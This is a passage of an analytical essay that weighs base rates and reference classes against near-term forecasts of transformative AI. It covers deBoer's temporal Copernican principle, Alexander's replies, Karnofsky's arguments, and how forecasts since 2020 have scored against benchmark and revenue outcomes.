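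A defender of AI forecasts would prefer a narrower class, such as technologies that had already attracted heavy investment and were making measurable progress. Suppose four of the 30 predictions fit that description. Applying Laplace's rule to those four alone gives a probability of 1/6, or 17%, more than five times the original estimate.

Much of that increase comes from Laplace's rule, which starts at 50% and falls less after four failures than after 30. All four predictions in the narrower class failed, so they are no evidence that such predictions do better. A better method starts from the other 26 predictions, for which the rule gives 1/28, or 3.6%. If that figure gets as much weight as ten predictions, four more failures lower it to 2.6%. If one of the four had come true, the result would be 9.7%. Narrowing the class therefore strengthens the case for AI forecasts only if predictions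 in the narrower class have come true more often.

It is hard to say whether they have, partly because the answer depends heavily on the deadline. Szilard's 1939 forecast of a nuclear chain reaction took slightly more than three years to come true, so with a three-year deadline, one of the best technological forecasts of the century would count as a failure. A narrow class would also have to include nuclear fusion, which has had decades of investment and measured progress but still hasn't produced a commercial power station.

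People with different views of AI will favour different reference classes. It would be fairer to choose the criteria before looking at the outcomes, and to report the results for several classes. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post about people who dismiss AI safety advocates as doomsday prophets, accepts this dismissal as a valid induction but calls it weak because it naively extends a historical trend. The less AI resembles the cases behind the trend, the weaker the induction is.

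People can also disagree about whether a prediction came true. *the doomers were right* argues that many warnings that people now laugh at came true by the standards of those who gave them. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people memorise less. Later generations mostly didn't mind, so they remember the warnings as foolish. Predictions of when a technology will arrive are easier to score, but forecasts of transformative AI are partly about its effects, and people may disagree about whether those have happened.

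### Arguing from a single example

In public arguments about AI, people often cite one old fear that came to nothing instead of counting past cases. Alexander's essay on what he calls the "coffeepocalypse" responds to someone who argued that AI would be safe because people had once feared coffee and it had turned out to be safe. He finds the argument so bad that he tries to work out what the people who use it could mean.

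People who argue from the record of failed predictions include fears of overpopulation and global cooling among their examples. These don't fit either of two claims they might be making. Overpopulation and global cooling aren't technologies, so they aren't evidence that most technologies turn out well. They were also expected to kill many people, not everyone, so they aren't evidence that predictions of the end of the world always fail. Disasters on the predicted scale have happened, including the Black Death and the Second World War.

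Alexander then notices that he had liked a similar argument for his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day after Rutherford dismissed atomic power. As an existence proof, this shows only that a confident dismissal can be wrong, just as one false alarm shows only that an alarm can be false. Few people on either side are certain enough for such examples to matter. Someone who doubts that she will win the lottery shouldn't change her mind because she hears about a past winner.

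More charitably, the example can be read as a reminder. The coffee story might remind readers of all the false alarms they have heard over their lives, and the Rutherford story might remind them of all the experts who turned out to be wrong. But people have also ignored real dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. To use either reminder, one would have to know which mistake is more common, and Alexander doubts that anyone has found out or could.

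He also considers whether the example could be one small piece of evidence among many, which depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose a listener thinks she is equally likely to be in a world where 90% of alarms are false or one where 50% are. An alarm chosen at random is 1.8 times as likely to be false in the first world, so learning that it was false should raise her confidence in that world from 50% to 64%. If the speaker went looking for a false alarm, her confidence should stay at 50%, because the speaker could easily have found one in either world, and even ten such examples would add very little.

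Alexander admits that he still doesn't understand what people who use the argument are thinking. He also points out that coffee is a poor example of a false alarm, because kings feared that people would plot revolutions in coffee houses, and people did plot them there.

### Why distrust can still be sensible

Alexander himself gives a better reason to distrust dramatic predictions than the coffee story. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer of fringe ancient history, and finding him obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously right, until he read the replies to them and was persuaded again. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, whose theories were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments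 from bad ones in that field, and went back to trusting professional archaeologists.

By Bayes' rule, an argument that would sound equally convincing whether its conclusion was true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the listener should keep her prior. A newcomer to AI who finds the case for 2027 compelling, and then finds the case for 2045 just as compelling, is in much the same position as Alexander was. The same reasoning applies equally to a persuasive argument that transformative AI must be decades away.

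Alexander uses this defence only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. Someone who knows a field well can catch more of the false arguments, so if an argument persuades her, that is better evidence that it is right. He is also glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments this way, because only they can find out that a basic belief is wrong.

*The failure of counter-arguments argument* takes nearly the opposite view about the dangers of AI. It argues that successful criticisms would have lowered belief in those dangers, so unsuccessful ones must raise it. This is correct, but the rise may be small. Suppose someone thinks the danger is 30% likely to be real, and expects critics to fail 95% of the time if it is real and 80% of the time if it isn't. Their failure raises her probability only to 34%. If she expected critics to fail just 30% of the time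 when the danger wasn't real, her probability would rise to 58%. The essay also mentions that the argument becomes easy to rephrase so that each criticism misses, which suggests that critics might often fail even if the danger weren't real.

Distrusting dramatic predictions also takes less time than studying them. Muehlhauser guessed that more than 40 hours of study would have let him see through the early AI optimists. At 40 hours each, studying 50 dramatic predictions a year would take 2,000 hours, about as long as a full-time job, so most people have to dismiss most of them without study.

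In another essay, Alexander warns against relying on rules that are almost always right. He describes a security guard who assumes that every noise is the wind and a doctor who tells every patient that their symptoms are nothing serious. Both are right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with the same answer painted on it could replace them, because their job is to catch the exceptions and they miss every one.

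*Rock is Strong*, a reply to that essay, defends the rock. A guard who suspected a robber at every noise would benefit from keeping the rock on his desk, as long as he still reacted to the sound of things being smashed. The doctor would see about 160,000 patients in her career. If she missed three cancers, one of them untreatable, she would have had to investigate 80,000 patients for each life she could have saved, and some healthy patients would have received needless treatment.

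The reply is harsher about a futurist who says that nothing ever changes, claiming that his score would collapse the first time something did. Whether it would depends on the scoring rule. Suppose one of 100 predicted upheavals happens. Someone who gave each a 0% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0100, and someone who gave each 1% gets 0.0099, which is hardly any better. A logarithmic rule penalizes forecasters more the less likely they thought the actual outcome was, so the 0% forecasts get an infinite penalty. A person who dismisses every upheaval can therefore have an excellent Brier score but be no help in spotting the one that matters.

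The rule becomes more dangerous when experts follow it without saying so. Suppose everybody knows that 99.9% of alarms are false, and several experts dismiss the latest one. A listener who assumes they judged it independently may become 99.999% sure that it is false. But if they all relied on the same rule, she should have stayed at 99.9%. Commentators who dismiss a forecast of transformative AI because people have always made such forecasts are likewise all repeating one piece of evidence.

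Anyone who uses a rule like this should decide in advance what evidence would make them abandon it. For AI, that might be a measured result that both sides had agreed would be unlikely if transformative AI were far away. If such a result were five times as likely with transformative AI less than three years away as it would be otherwise, it would raise the illustrative 3% probability to about 13%.

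## Whether it is unlikely to live at an extraordinary time

Even without a list of failed predictions, a sceptic can argue that most periods of history contain nothing that changes civilisation, so the present one probably doesn't either. The strength of this argument depends on how one divides history into periods, and different divisions give estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds.

### deBoer's temporal Copernican principle

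In cosmology, the Copernican principle holds that people don't observe the universe from a special place. In 2024 the essayist Freddie deBoer extended the idea to time in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, a reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to cause an enormous revolution soon. deBoer supposed that humanity will last 300,000 years, of which about 250,000 have passed, and that Harari will live for 100. Such a life covers 0.033% of human existence (deBoer wrote 0.33%, apparently a slip). He concluded that people should start out extremely sceptical of any claim that they live at a turning point for civilisation.

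He also argues that people tend to overrate the importance of their own time because everyone experiences the world from its centre. He accepts that someone could live at a special time, but would want extraordinary evidence of it.

In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Alexander tested deBoer's method on past events. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Alexander was writing 41 years later. By deBoer's method, the chance that the closest call in 300,000 years would fall in the last 41 was about 0.014%. The method fails here because nobody in the Stone Age could have started a nuclear war.

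### Counting years, people or progress

Alexander, adapting an argument of Toby Ord's, says the right unit depends on the event. Asteroid strikes are equally likely in every year, so deBoer's method suits them. Great playwrights appear in proportion to the number of people. About 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so there is about a 7% chance that the greatest playwright so far is alive now. deBoer had mentioned the same 7%, but as evidence of how few people live in the present.

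Alexander thinks major inventions follow technological and economic progress. In absolute terms, two thirds of all economic growth happened during deBoer's life, as world output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion a year. Alexander prefers to measure proportional growth, because a rise in a farm's yield from 10 bushels to 100 matters more than a rise from 10,000 to 10,100. By that measure, about 20% of economic progress happened during deBoer's life. A rough reading of productivity data gives about 15%, which is the figure Alexander settles on.

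He then borrows the economist Robin Hanson's definition of a singularity, an economic change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two such changes, so Alexander doubles 15% and puts the chance of another in a lifetime at about 30%. The table applies nearly the same reasoning to each unit, assuming a 100-year life and the same risk every year:

| Unit | Share in one lifetime | Chance of a new revolution in a lifetime | Chance within 3 years |
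|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 0.033% | 0.07% | 0.002% |
| People | 7% | 14% | 0.43% |
| Proportional progress | 15% | 28% | 1.0% |

The last row may be too low, because Alexander measured the 15% over the roughly 40 years that deBoer had already lived. Spreading it over 40 years instead of 100 gives 2.4% for three years.

*To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer's answer, relied on the economist Robert Gordon's finding that American growth and innovation have slowed since about 1970. About 15% of American babies died in their first year in the 1910s, falling to 2.6% in 1960 and 0.6% in 2010. A visitor from 1910 would have found life in 1960 transformed by plumbing, electricity and cars, while a visitor from 1960 would have recognised most of the household technology of 2010. deBoer added that Alexander's reasoning would have given people in the 1860s or 1910s just as much cause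 to think their times were extraordinary.

By deBoer's own account, those people would have been right. He thinks the century after 1870 transformed human life, even though it was only one century in 3,000, so his principle would have misled anyone who applied it then. The slowdown is a better objection, because Alexander's estimate assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. If the pace halved, the chance of a revolution within three years would also roughly halve.

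### The most influential century

The philosopher William MacAskill argued that the present is probably not the most influential time in history, partly because so many people may live after us. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, works through the numbers for a similar argument. If humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years and will last about as long again, human history will span 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, and the chance that any given century is the most important is between 0.1% and 0.001%. If civilisation can last for billions of years, the chance is below one in ten million.

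Ord replied to MacAskill that giving every century the same chance is the wrong prior. He argued that when a range of dates has no natural end, the probability should shrink as the dates get further away. Also, some events that would make a century uniquely influential can happen only once. If people had a 1% chance of going extinct in each century they reached, the chance of extinction happening in the hundredth century would be only 0.37%, because it might well have happened already.

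Karnofsky makes the related point that if billions of years lie ahead, people alive now are among the very first, which makes it more plausible that their time is unusually important. He thinks one could reasonably give humanity a 10% chance of launching a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years. That averages 0.1% per century, far below the 15–30% chance he gives this century of being the most important. To raise 0.1% to 15%, the evidence would have to be about 180 times as likely if this century is the most important as if it isn't. Starting from one in ten million, it would have to be nearly two million times as likely.

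The claim that this century is the most influential ever is much stronger than the claim that it will contain transformative AI, because only one century can be the most influential, while many can contain a change that transforms civilisation. Karnofsky's probabilities from 2021 illustrate the difference. He gives about a two-thirds chance that AI able to automate nearly all the work behind scientific progress will arrive by 2100. If it does, he gives at least a 50% chance that humans will soon stop being the main force in world events, and then at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a galactic civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying the three gives about 17%.

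Someone who doubts the last two steps can accept MacAskill's conclusion and still expect transformative AI this century. Accepting both steps limits how likely she can think its arrival is. For example, if she thinks transformative AI arriving this century would have a 25% chance of making it the most influential century, and she gives this century a 0.1% chance of being the most influential, she can give transformative AI at most a 0.4% chance of arriving this century.

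### What economic growth says about the near future

Karnofsky thinks this century looks unusual even without considering the details of AI. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and science may have advanced more in the last five centuries than in all the time before. Programmable computers are less than a century old. Growth also can't continue at its present rate for more than about another 80 centuries, because even at 2% a year the economy would by then have multiplied by about 10⁶⁹.

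Eighty centuries is short compared with the age of the species, but it contains more than 2,600 three-year periods. The fact that growth must slow or stop at some point in that time is therefore almost no evidence about the next three years.

The usual economic objection is that the world doesn't change that fast. Output has grown by a few per cent a year for 200 years, while the AI Karnofsky has in mind might make it grow by 100% a year or more, and growth in the richest countries showed no sign of speeding up. He answers that growth has mostly accelerated over economic history, so the last 200 years may be a temporary pause in that acceleration. An Open Philanthropy report that extended the long-run trend projected that explosive growth would begin between 2043 and 2065. Another of its reports defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three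 years, and found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

Karnofsky concedes that the objection makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier, though he still gave that more than a 10% chance. deBoer thinks the slowdown since 1970 makes continued exponential progress hard to believe, and that growth may well slow further. The long-run record shows that the growth rate can change enormously. But even a projection based on renewed acceleration reaches explosive growth only in the 2040s, so it is poor support for a forecast of 2029.

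*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a forum post, uses a Copernican argument against extending trends in a straight line. If AI kept growing until it used the energy of whole stars, and humanity were not unique, astronomers should be able to see the results elsewhere. They don't, so either humanity is unique or such trends stop. The author expects some limit before human energy use has grown by another five to seven powers of ten. Even if he is right, such a limit is little evidence about the next few years, because AI could transform civilisation while using a tiny fraction of that energy. A commenter objected that astronomers may see nothing simply because other civilisations are rare.

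### deBoer's bet

In February 2026 deBoer proposed a test with a much nearer deadline, offering to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy in three years, according to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes deBoer as saying that he chose economic measures because terms such as AGI are too vague and let people change the criteria later.

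deBoer would win only if all 17 of his conditions held on 14 February 2029. American unemployment would have to be no higher than 18%, for example, and real output between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026. No occupational category could have lost half its jobs.

Alexander balked at the offer, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). In late February 2026, traders in Manifold's play-money prediction market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning if Alexander had agreed.

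The other 39% is not the traders' estimate of an economic upheaval. Manifold had a separate market for each condition, and traders gave the condition about occupations only a 71% chance of holding. Some commenters thought it might cover very small occupations, such as interpreters and translators. If so, deBoer could lose even if the economy as a whole hardly changed. He could also win during an upheaval, because output could grow by more than 10% a year for three years without exceeding his limit.

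In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would exist by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. He bases the near-term dates largely on the steady growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. He leaves some probability for dates after 2045 partly out of respect for the outside view.

He expects employers to take some further time to use such AI widely, and gives a 25% chance that it will be doing half of all knowledge work within three years of becoming able to. Multiplying the two 25% figures gives about 6%, and deBoer's deadline comes little more than a year after the end of 2027. The two men therefore seem to disagree more about what will happen in the decades after February 2029 than about what will happen by then.

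### How far this prior can lower a near-term probability

In a later essay, *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer says the best bet anyone can make is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. That is true of a single day even if an upheaval is fairly near. If an upheaval had a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning on any given day, betting against it would succeed 99.99% of the time, yet the chance of one within three years would be about 10%, the same as Ord's figure for transformative AI.

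The strength of evidence needed to reach a 10% probability of transformative AI within three years depends on the unit counted. Counting progress gives a starting probability of 1.0%, so the evidence must be about 11 times as likely if transformative AI will arrive in that time as if it won't. The evidence must be about 25 times as likely if we start from the figure for people, and about 5,600 times as likely if we start from the figure for calendar years.

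The figure for calendar years is a poor place to start, because it gives a year in the Stone Age the same chance of producing advanced AI as a year today. Applied only to the 70 years from 1956 to 2025, in which people have tried to build AI, Gott's formula gives about a 4% chance of AGI within three years. Davidson's calendar-year version, which has a more cautious starting point, gives about 0.8%. That starting point already accounts for how rarely transformative technologies appear, so lowering the result again because extraordinary times are rare would count the same fact twice.

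Alexander calls such priors "easy-come, easy-go". The chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but someone who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. A commenter on deBoer's essay similarly notes that the low rate of plane crashes does not reassure a passenger who has just seen a wing come off.

Both examples involve evidence that nobody could mistake, but people disagree about how strong the evidence from AI is. Alexander sees steady, measurable improvement towards human-level work. deBoer sees impressive tricks that fall short of what companies promise and are too unreliable for many important jobs. If the evidence is three times as likely with transformative AI less than three years away as otherwise, a 0.8% prior rises to 2.4% and a 4% prior to 11%. If it is 11 times as likely, they rise to 8% and 31%. The more cautious prior lowers the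 final probability by a factor of about four or five. To keep that probability below 1%, a sceptic would have to start from the cautious prior and also show that the evidence from AI has almost no weight.

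## How forecasts of AI progress have scored since 2020

Early AI researchers seldom attached probabilities to their forecasts, and most of their deadlines were decades away. Since 2020, several groups have collected dated, numerical forecasts from hundreds of people, and some of these can now be checked. Many forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, while others overestimated how much it would speed up AI research or change the wider world.

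### Benchmark scores that beat the forecasts

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the organisers published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist.

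Three of the questions concerned the scores of language models on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Before the event, participants had given these outcomes the following probabilities:

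| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The chance of all four outcomes can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so the superforecasters' figures imply at most a 1 in 43 chance of the combination, and the specialists' figures at most 1 in 12. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of 1 in 32,000, but faster progress in AI would raise all four results together.

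The same people overestimated progress in climate technology, so they evidently don't underrate every new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million.

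Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. This supports the general idea behind the track-record claim, that a forecaster who expects nothing remarkable is hard to beat. On the AI questions, though, assuming no change would have done even worse than the experts, who expected some progress but too little.

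A later panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute underestimated AI again. In November and December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

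That result comes from too few problems to show that AI is four years ahead of schedule. GPT-5.2 achieved its score on the benchmark's set from the third quarter of 2025, which a reader of the post pointed out had only 15 problems. It solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different problems. Five successes in 15 are compatible with a long-run success rate between about 15% and 58%, and even 15% is above the panel's median for 2026. The benchmark's problems also change over time, and models may do worse on later sets.

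The panel's forecasts of task length have a firmer basis. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, based on how long a human expert would need. When the panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

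The median expert also gave a 50% chance that this figure would reach eight hours by 2030. If it doubled only once a year from May 2026, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027.

### People who expected rapid progress

Perhaps these panels did badly because their members were too sceptical of AI. A survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, gives a way to check. Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

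| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
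| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These enthusiasts predicted benchmark scores well. They were almost exactly right about two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where scores rose by 9 percentage points instead of the predicted 16. Cybench was one of the two they underestimated. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and many thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores in case a model that was good at hacking attracted scrutiny.

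They underestimated revenue by almost half, a kind of error sceptics would not expect from them. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' revenue at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8 times. Even tripling the corrected figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

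This forecasting error was large, but the amount was small compared with the world economy. $30.4 billion is equivalent to roughly 0.025% of annual world output, which is about $120 trillion, so a company's revenue can grow nearly fivefold without changing civilisation. Meanwhile, the enthusiasts overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. The few who expected more than 5% of Americans to name it as the main problem were too high by a factor of at least eight.

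The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers of its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents doubted that a model could meaningfully help non-experts with such weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

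Respondents who expected machines to surpass workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found almost no correlation between accuracy on its 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks. A good score over one year, or even three, therefore helps little in choosing between a forecaster whose median forecast is 2030 and one whose median is 2045.

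### AI 2027 and the speed of AI research

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, goes much further than these surveys. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading company in early 2027, speeds up AI research, and leads to superintelligence by the end of that year. The authors wanted a story detailed enough to check. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that adding detail made the story less likely to be true, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

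In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 portion of its AI 2027 scenario. For each measurable prediction, it estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. For example, if a change was forecast to take 12 months but took 18, progress was at about 67% of the forecast pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 65%.

The figure depends on the averaging method. It comes from averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the category averages. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. Later in 2026 the authors put the pace at roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. By then they had dropped some expired predictions, including benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, so part of the improvement may come from this change.

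Some individual results repeat the pattern in the AI Digest survey. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

The prediction that matters most for the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, had the lowest score, at 17%. One of the graders wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point, not because the speed-up had grown slowly. For example, suppose the scenario had AI making research 10% faster at the start and 30% faster a year later, but the true figures were 0% and 14%. Measured from the assumed start, the speed-up would have risen by only 4 of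 the planned 20 percentage points, a pace of 20%. Measured from the true start, it would have risen by 14 points, or 70% of the plan.

The AI Futures Project revised its starting point because a randomised trial by METR found that experienced open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, by contrast, the median answer was that AI roughly doubled their coding speed. Even if that is right, research as a whole would speed up by much less, because researchers also have to wait for computing power. When a reader complained that nearly all the evidence was subjective, the AI Futures Project agreed that it badly needed better estimates. Forecasts of research automation are the hardest to score because people still disagree about how much research has already been automated.

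The scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 include $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation for the leading company, and AI that makes software research 1.9 times as fast. The grader says revenue has moved further ahead of the scenario since the first grading.

Task length looks much less likely to keep up. In the first grading, it was on pace with a typical path from the authors' 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of an erroneous graph they had published. That typical path gets steeper, though, and reaches 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. METR's May figure of 3.1 hours would have to double more than five times in under eight months to reach that length.

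At 65% of the forecast pace, the scenario's progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, its authors moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. So far this is a much smaller error than Simon and Newell's, whose ten-year chess forecast took 40 years to come true. But the predictions for 2025 cover only the developments leading up to the extraordinary events, and a scenario can be right about revenue and computing power for two years and still be wrong about superintelligence.

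Kokotajlo had made a similar attempt in 2021, in a post called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander judges that Kokotajlo got nearly everything right, though Alexander helped write the newer scenario and so has an interest in Kokotajlo's reputation. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but this happened in 2022. He also predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China about a year and a half later than they occurred. His notable overestimate was of a social effect, a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

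### Why an expected date can recede while scores rise

The forecasting site Metaculus has asked since 2020 when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, which must pass several quite different tests. Ord noted that expected waits for AGI on the site had shortened dramatically. At the end of December 2024, the median date in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 14 October 2026.

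The median forecast on Metaculus then began to move later. By 31 August 2025 it was 19 April 2027, and on 26 July 2026 the site's list of AGI questions gave 23 August 2028. Over those 11 months the forecast date moved 16 months later, while AI scored higher on tests than several forecasts had predicted.

The simplest explanation is that time passed and the system hadn't appeared. In August 2025 the forecasters gave a 25% chance that it would arrive before 9 January 2026 and a 50% chance that it would arrive before 19 April 2027. Spreading the probability evenly between those dates puts about 36% of it before 26 July 2026. When the system hadn't arrived by that day, the 36% was ruled out, and the median moved to the date that divides the remaining 64% in half. If nothing else changed, that date would be around the middle of 2029.

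The actual median was almost a year earlier than that. The same calculation from December 2024 to August 2025 gives a median around the end of 2027, but the actual median was April 2027. If the forecasters updated consistently, they must have taken the other news of those months as a sign of faster progress, even though their published date kept moving later. They may not have updated consistently, since new people joined and others may have left old forecasts unchanged. Either way, a median that moves later is poor evidence that progress has slowed.

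Forecasters can also move an expected date later because they learn that a test means less than they thought. Suppose an index of test results stands at 40 and a forecaster expects it to rise by 10 points a year. She thinks that transformative AI will arrive when the index reaches 100, in six years. A year later it stands at 55, five points above her forecast, but AI systems are less useful at work than she had expected at that score. She now thinks that the index must reach 145. Even at the faster rate of 15 points a year, that will take another six years, so her expected date is a year later than before.

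Lifland and Erdil disagree roughly over how well benchmarks show how close AI is to doing people's jobs. Erdil thinks they are a poorer guide than Lifland does. Epoch AI points out that Erdil's longer timeline does not come from expecting slower progress on benchmarks.

The debate over AI's forecasting ability shows how hard it is to tell when an ability has arrived. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while Cowen expected it in one to two. In a July 2026 post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute reported that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own benchmark.

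Critics replied that it was too easy to score well on the benchmark. Some of its questions come with the current prediction-market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten the price they were given. A system could therefore score well on those questions by copying the price. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the superforecasters who expected an early win for AI had already argued that it wouldn't mean much in practice.

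A later contest with a different design gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had won by 20. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual AI system. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but withdrew that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In forecasting, success on the benchmark seems to have come months, not decades, before the ability itself, and Silver's estimate looks far too long.

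Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have also moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracked a group of named people, most of whom moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. Only one did so in 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the group who changed their forecast moved it earlier again. A consistent forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next change, and this record gives little basis for predicting it.

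### Predictions of general AI within a year or two

The clearest failures since 2020 are predictions that something close to human intelligence would arrive almost at once. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, but it did not. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could.

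Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025. None did. His forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, where lower is better. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win an olympiad gold medal, which it did, and their forecast scored much worse, at 0.95.

In January 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would become smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027. The forecast is not yet due, though 2026 is nearly over. AI may already meet the "almost all humans" part in forecasting, because Wilson's contest compared it with some of the world's best forecasters, but the "almost everything" part is much more demanding.

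Suppose for illustration that he gave 30% to 2026, 30% to 2027, 35% to 2028 through 2030, and 5% to later dates. If 2026 ends without such a system, the chance for 2027 rises to 30 ÷ 70, or 43%. Missing the first year would hardly discredit him, but having no such system by the end of 2030 would.

Predictions that general AI will arrive within a year or two still fit the poor historical record, as do some predictions of quick social effects, such as a wave of propaganda or a surge of public concern. These examples are few, and people remember them because they were bold, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them. On benchmarks, the largest errors since 2022 have been underestimates, so the record no longer supports expecting less progress than forecasters predict. Simon's failed prediction from 1960 is the wrong reference class for a forecast of next year's test scores, and so isn't a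 good reason to discount one.
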